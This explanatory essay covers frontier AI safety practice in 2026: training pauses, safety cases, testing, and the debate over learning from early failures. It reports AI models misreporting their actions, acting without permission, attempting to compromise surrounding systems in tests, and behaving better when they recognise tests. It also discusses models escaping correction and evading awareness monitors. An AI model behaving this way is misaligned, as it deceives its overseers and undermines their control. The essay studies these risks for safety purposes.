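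GPT-6.1 Astra shows how far a developer can get without such a theory. OpenAI cancelled its release in late September 2026. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at telling users honestly what it had done, and that it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. This would save the cost of pretraining, and it is sensible if the later training caused the problems, but any fault in the base model would carry over.

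Faults can also spread from one model to another, because developers use models to write training data and to score other models' work. For example, a model trained on a dishonest grader's scores can become dishonest too. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report on the September guidelines, says that OpenAI wants developers to be able to trace every such use of a misaligned model so that they can undo its effects.

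### Tests that the model recognises

Unlike a metal wing in a wind tunnel, an AI model might behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run.

How much this weakens a clean result depends on the pattern of recognition. Suppose a model misbehaves in one task in a thousand, except when it recognises a test, when it always behaves. A developer who wants a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once needs this many tests:

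| Share of tests that the model recognises | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,000 |
| 2% | about 3,060 |
| 20.6% | about 3,780 |
| 90% | about 30,000 |
| 100% | no number is enough |

At 20.6%, the developer needs only about a quarter more tests, so the level in that experiment matters less than its tenfold rise within one run.

The table's figures also depend on the model recognising tests at random. In practice the tests that matter most may be the easiest to recognise. Developers can take ordinary office tasks from real use, but they have to stage a chance to steal a password or disable a monitor, and staged scenes tend to look artificial. A model that recognised only a fifth of its tests, but every test of dangerous behaviour, would pass all the dangerous ones, and the developer would learn nothing about how it behaves when the danger is real.

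In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports its safety tests, OpenAI says that the model's awareness of being tested limits what its alignment results show about behaviour outside tests. The September guidelines tell developers to track this awareness and to set thresholds that block a run. But developers can count only the awareness they detect, so a model that stopped mentioning its suspicions could stay below the threshold. OpenAI forecasts misbehaviour after release by replaying past conversations, which gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested, but this method works least well for models that use tools.

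### OpenAI holds its largest run

In August 2026 OpenAI had evidence that its coming model, Astra, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help, and it had just had an incident with other models. On 18 August it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It was also keeping its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller training runs and evaluations to see how the models behaved, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

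The cost of pausing a run depends on what the chips do in the meantime. A cluster of 100,000 chips at $2 an hour costs $4.8 million a day. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement, so leaving that many chips idle would have cost $48 million. If the worst accident would cost $10 billion, lowering its probability by about half a percentage point would justify that cost. The chips almost certainly had other work, so the pause would have cost less and been easier to justify.

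Smaller runs were well suited to testing the isolated cluster and its monitors. This equipment is much the same whatever the size of the run, so a fault in it should appear in a small run too. Smaller runs were less suited to showing whether a larger model will stay honest, because researchers have no accepted way to predict a larger model's conduct from smaller ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the restart to new safety and security requirements and gives no results from the smaller runs, so outsiders can't tell whether any result could have changed the decision. If none could, the smaller runs had no value as information about the large one, though the delay still gave engineers time to strengthen the equipment.

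Those requirements left at least one gap. About three weeks after the restart, another incident led OpenAI to stop training its most capable models again, this time for 11 days. Reinforcement learning and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October. The smaller runs had not exposed every weakness in the test setup, though the August hold may still have prevented other failures.

A company that delays also loses ground to its competitors. Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, later cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards. According to the Greek outlet Infocom, Anthropic delayed pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and told TechCrunch it had decided to do so independently of any security incident. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against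 other AI systems, but he adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. If he is right about defence, waiting would also leave people less able to protect themselves, because dangerous models elsewhere would keep improving.

### A written argument before each run

On 28 September OpenAI went further, proposing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally the documents would be safety cases like those that nuclear plant operators and aircraft makers prepare. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and accepts that AI developers will struggle to make theirs as rigorous, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

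Under the guidelines, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. Managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case and any incident, including in their performance reviews. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not use of the finished model inside the company or by customers.

By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. During research, when the company is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. As the model gets wider access, the company has to rely more on the model's own alignment. Test pilots similarly stay near the runway until an aircraft has shown that it handles well.

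OpenAI also gave outsiders some access. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose work is meant to complement the safety cases. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

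On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would be whether they can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of 7.4, which means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

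Researchers can forecast perplexity from small runs, so a developer could know before a run roughly which threshold it would cross. But according to Infocom, Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures, and that perplexity doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits.

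### How strong such an argument can be

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes four parts of a safety case: objectives that define what counts as safe enough, arguments for why the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the arguments hold. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise. Good test results, however many, are therefore not a safety case unless the developer also explains why those tests are enough.

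In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues set the objective at less than one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. Being 95% sure of this from operating experience alone would take about 30 million years without such an event. The claim therefore has to rest on an argument, which may be wrong. If there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, the yearly chance of such an event if it does must be below one in 100,000 to meet the objective. A developer whose models have surprised it several times in a year would have trouble defending either the 1% or the one in 100,000.

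The easiest safety argument to support is that a model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried, but this argument gets weaker as models improve. OpenAI concluded by 1 September that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety rules, so the argument no longer holds for cyberattacks by that model. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards work or that the model won't use its abilities to do harm. Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of significantly more dangerous systems, and Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

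In other industries, practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they are, and critics say they can give a false sense of security.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise how AI researchers have borrowed the method. In their view, existing proposals mostly argue that a finished model is safe because its developer can't find anything wrong with it. Aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, and the tests before release are only one step in the argument for their safety. They warn of "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision already made.

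OpenAI's proposal answers part of this criticism, because the argument would be made before training continues instead of just before release. But Feakins and colleagues also object to making separate cases for separate stages, since decisions at one stage affect the next, and the September guidelines cover a single stage. For example, a safety case for the next round of reinforcement learning on GPT-6.1 Astra's base model would have to consider the effects of pretraining.

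Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Feakins and colleagues discuss, objects to safety cases altogether. He argues that they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. The two positions are close in practice. A manager can ask whoever writes the safety case to state beforehand which result would stop the run, since a safety case is only a paper exercise if no result would.

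### Learning from one model to the next

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports some success at learning from the failures of a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI suspended access. The company turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows whole sequences of actions, since each step can look harmless on its own. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI also found that improving a model on tests taken from real incidents made it behave more safely in later use.

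OpenAI next compared two released models. It built a test around the hardest tasks from an evaluation in which its agents had gone wrong, to see whether a model would try to compromise the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried in 56% of tests, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI credits the improvement to changes ranging from the pretraining data to the grading of reinforcement learning.

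OpenAI ran these tests on its own models. Seeing no attempts is also not conclusive, because a model that made no attempt in 100 tests could still make one up to 3% of the time. The test copied a failure the company already knew about, so Astra's result is good evidence that its engineers had fixed that failure and much weaker evidence about others. Gains like Astra's may not last, because further training can undo an earlier fix. Within a month, GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at honesty and at staying within what it was permitted to do.

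Anthropic tested the same idea more directly in an August 2026 study in which AI researchers mitigated ten chosen alignment failures. The result suggests that developers can often do something about a failure once they know what is wrong. But even if the ten had been a random sample and the researchers had repaired every one completely, ten successes would be compatible with a success rate as low as 74% on similar failures. The sample wasn't random, because somebody had to identify each failure before choosing it. The study therefore can't show how many failures would have gone unnoticed, or whether the same remedies would work on a model that was trying to hide the fault.

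### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think developers will lose the ability to learn from failures just when it matters most. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers must get the first system able to escape correction right on the first attempt. Until then, people can switch off a faulty model and train another, but a system with different goals that can escape correction can prevent them from doing so. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

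Yudkowsky and Soares don't dispute that developers can learn from weaker systems, but they doubt the lessons will hold for stronger ones, because a weaker system has never had a real opportunity to escape. A model might behave well for years because resistance would fail, then behave differently once resistance could succeed. AI developers have no calculation comparable to the one physicists used to show that an atomic bomb would not ignite the air.

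*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes when trial and error breaks down. It fails if capabilities jump so quickly that people have no time to respond, or if a system hides its faults until it is too late. It can also fail without deception, when people don't notice a problem or don't know to look for it. Wentworth thinks training on human approval makes this worse because it rewards whatever looks good to the human judges. He argues that developers will probably fix the problems anyway if trial and error works, so researchers do the most good by preparing for the cases where it doesn't.

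Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try but rejects the claim that they can't learn much about it beforehand. He argues that researchers can build small versions of the failures they fear and test remedies, as they do in any other field. He thinks the lack of a second chance affects the scientific problem less than the institutional one, which becomes much harder because nothing forces a company to solve alignment before pressing on.

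OpenAI makes a practical version of the same case in a July 2026 post. It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer should release a model to a few people under close watch, be ready to withdraw it, and use what goes wrong to improve the tests before widening access. On this view, weaker systems show the same problems earlier, while they are still easy to fix.

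### Do early failures resemble late ones?

Both camps accept that developers can fix many faults in weaker models but cannot repair a failure at the last step. They disagree about whether the failures before that step resemble those after it.

Suppose ten kinds of failure could each be fatal in a system that can escape correction, and developers have a 99% chance of preventing each kind they have seen in weaker models and a 50% chance of preventing each kind they haven't.

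| Kinds of failure that appear only after the critical point | Chance that everything goes right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 46% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 12% |

More practice on weaker models hardly changes the lower rows. If developers prevent familiar failures 99.9% of the time, the chance rises from 90% to 99% when all ten kinds appear early, but only from 23% to 25% when two of them don't. Someone who thinks there are no late kinds should therefore want more testing and faster learning, while someone who thinks there are two should want to stop before the critical point until researchers have another way to find them.

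In the heat-flow example, engineers likewise learned little about much larger engines from one firing, and would have had no warning if the coolant began to boil. Christiano and OpenAI expect the error to change smoothly enough for developers to track it as they scale up in small steps, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to jump.

The record so far partly supports both sides. OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways that tests written for earlier models had missed, as one would expect if new abilities bring new failures. But it failed during limited use, and the company could suspend it and try again. Developers could make the record more informative by recording their predictions before testing each new model, then listing which of its serious failures the previous model had already shown. If the previous model had consistently shown a large share of them, that would support Christiano's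 side, although the list would include only models that people could switch off.

The hardest kind of failure to learn about from testing is the one Yudkowsky and Soares care about most, in which a system takes a real chance to escape correction. A weaker model has no such chance, so researchers have to stage one. They learn something from the result only if the model believes the chance is real, and models are getting better at recognising tests.
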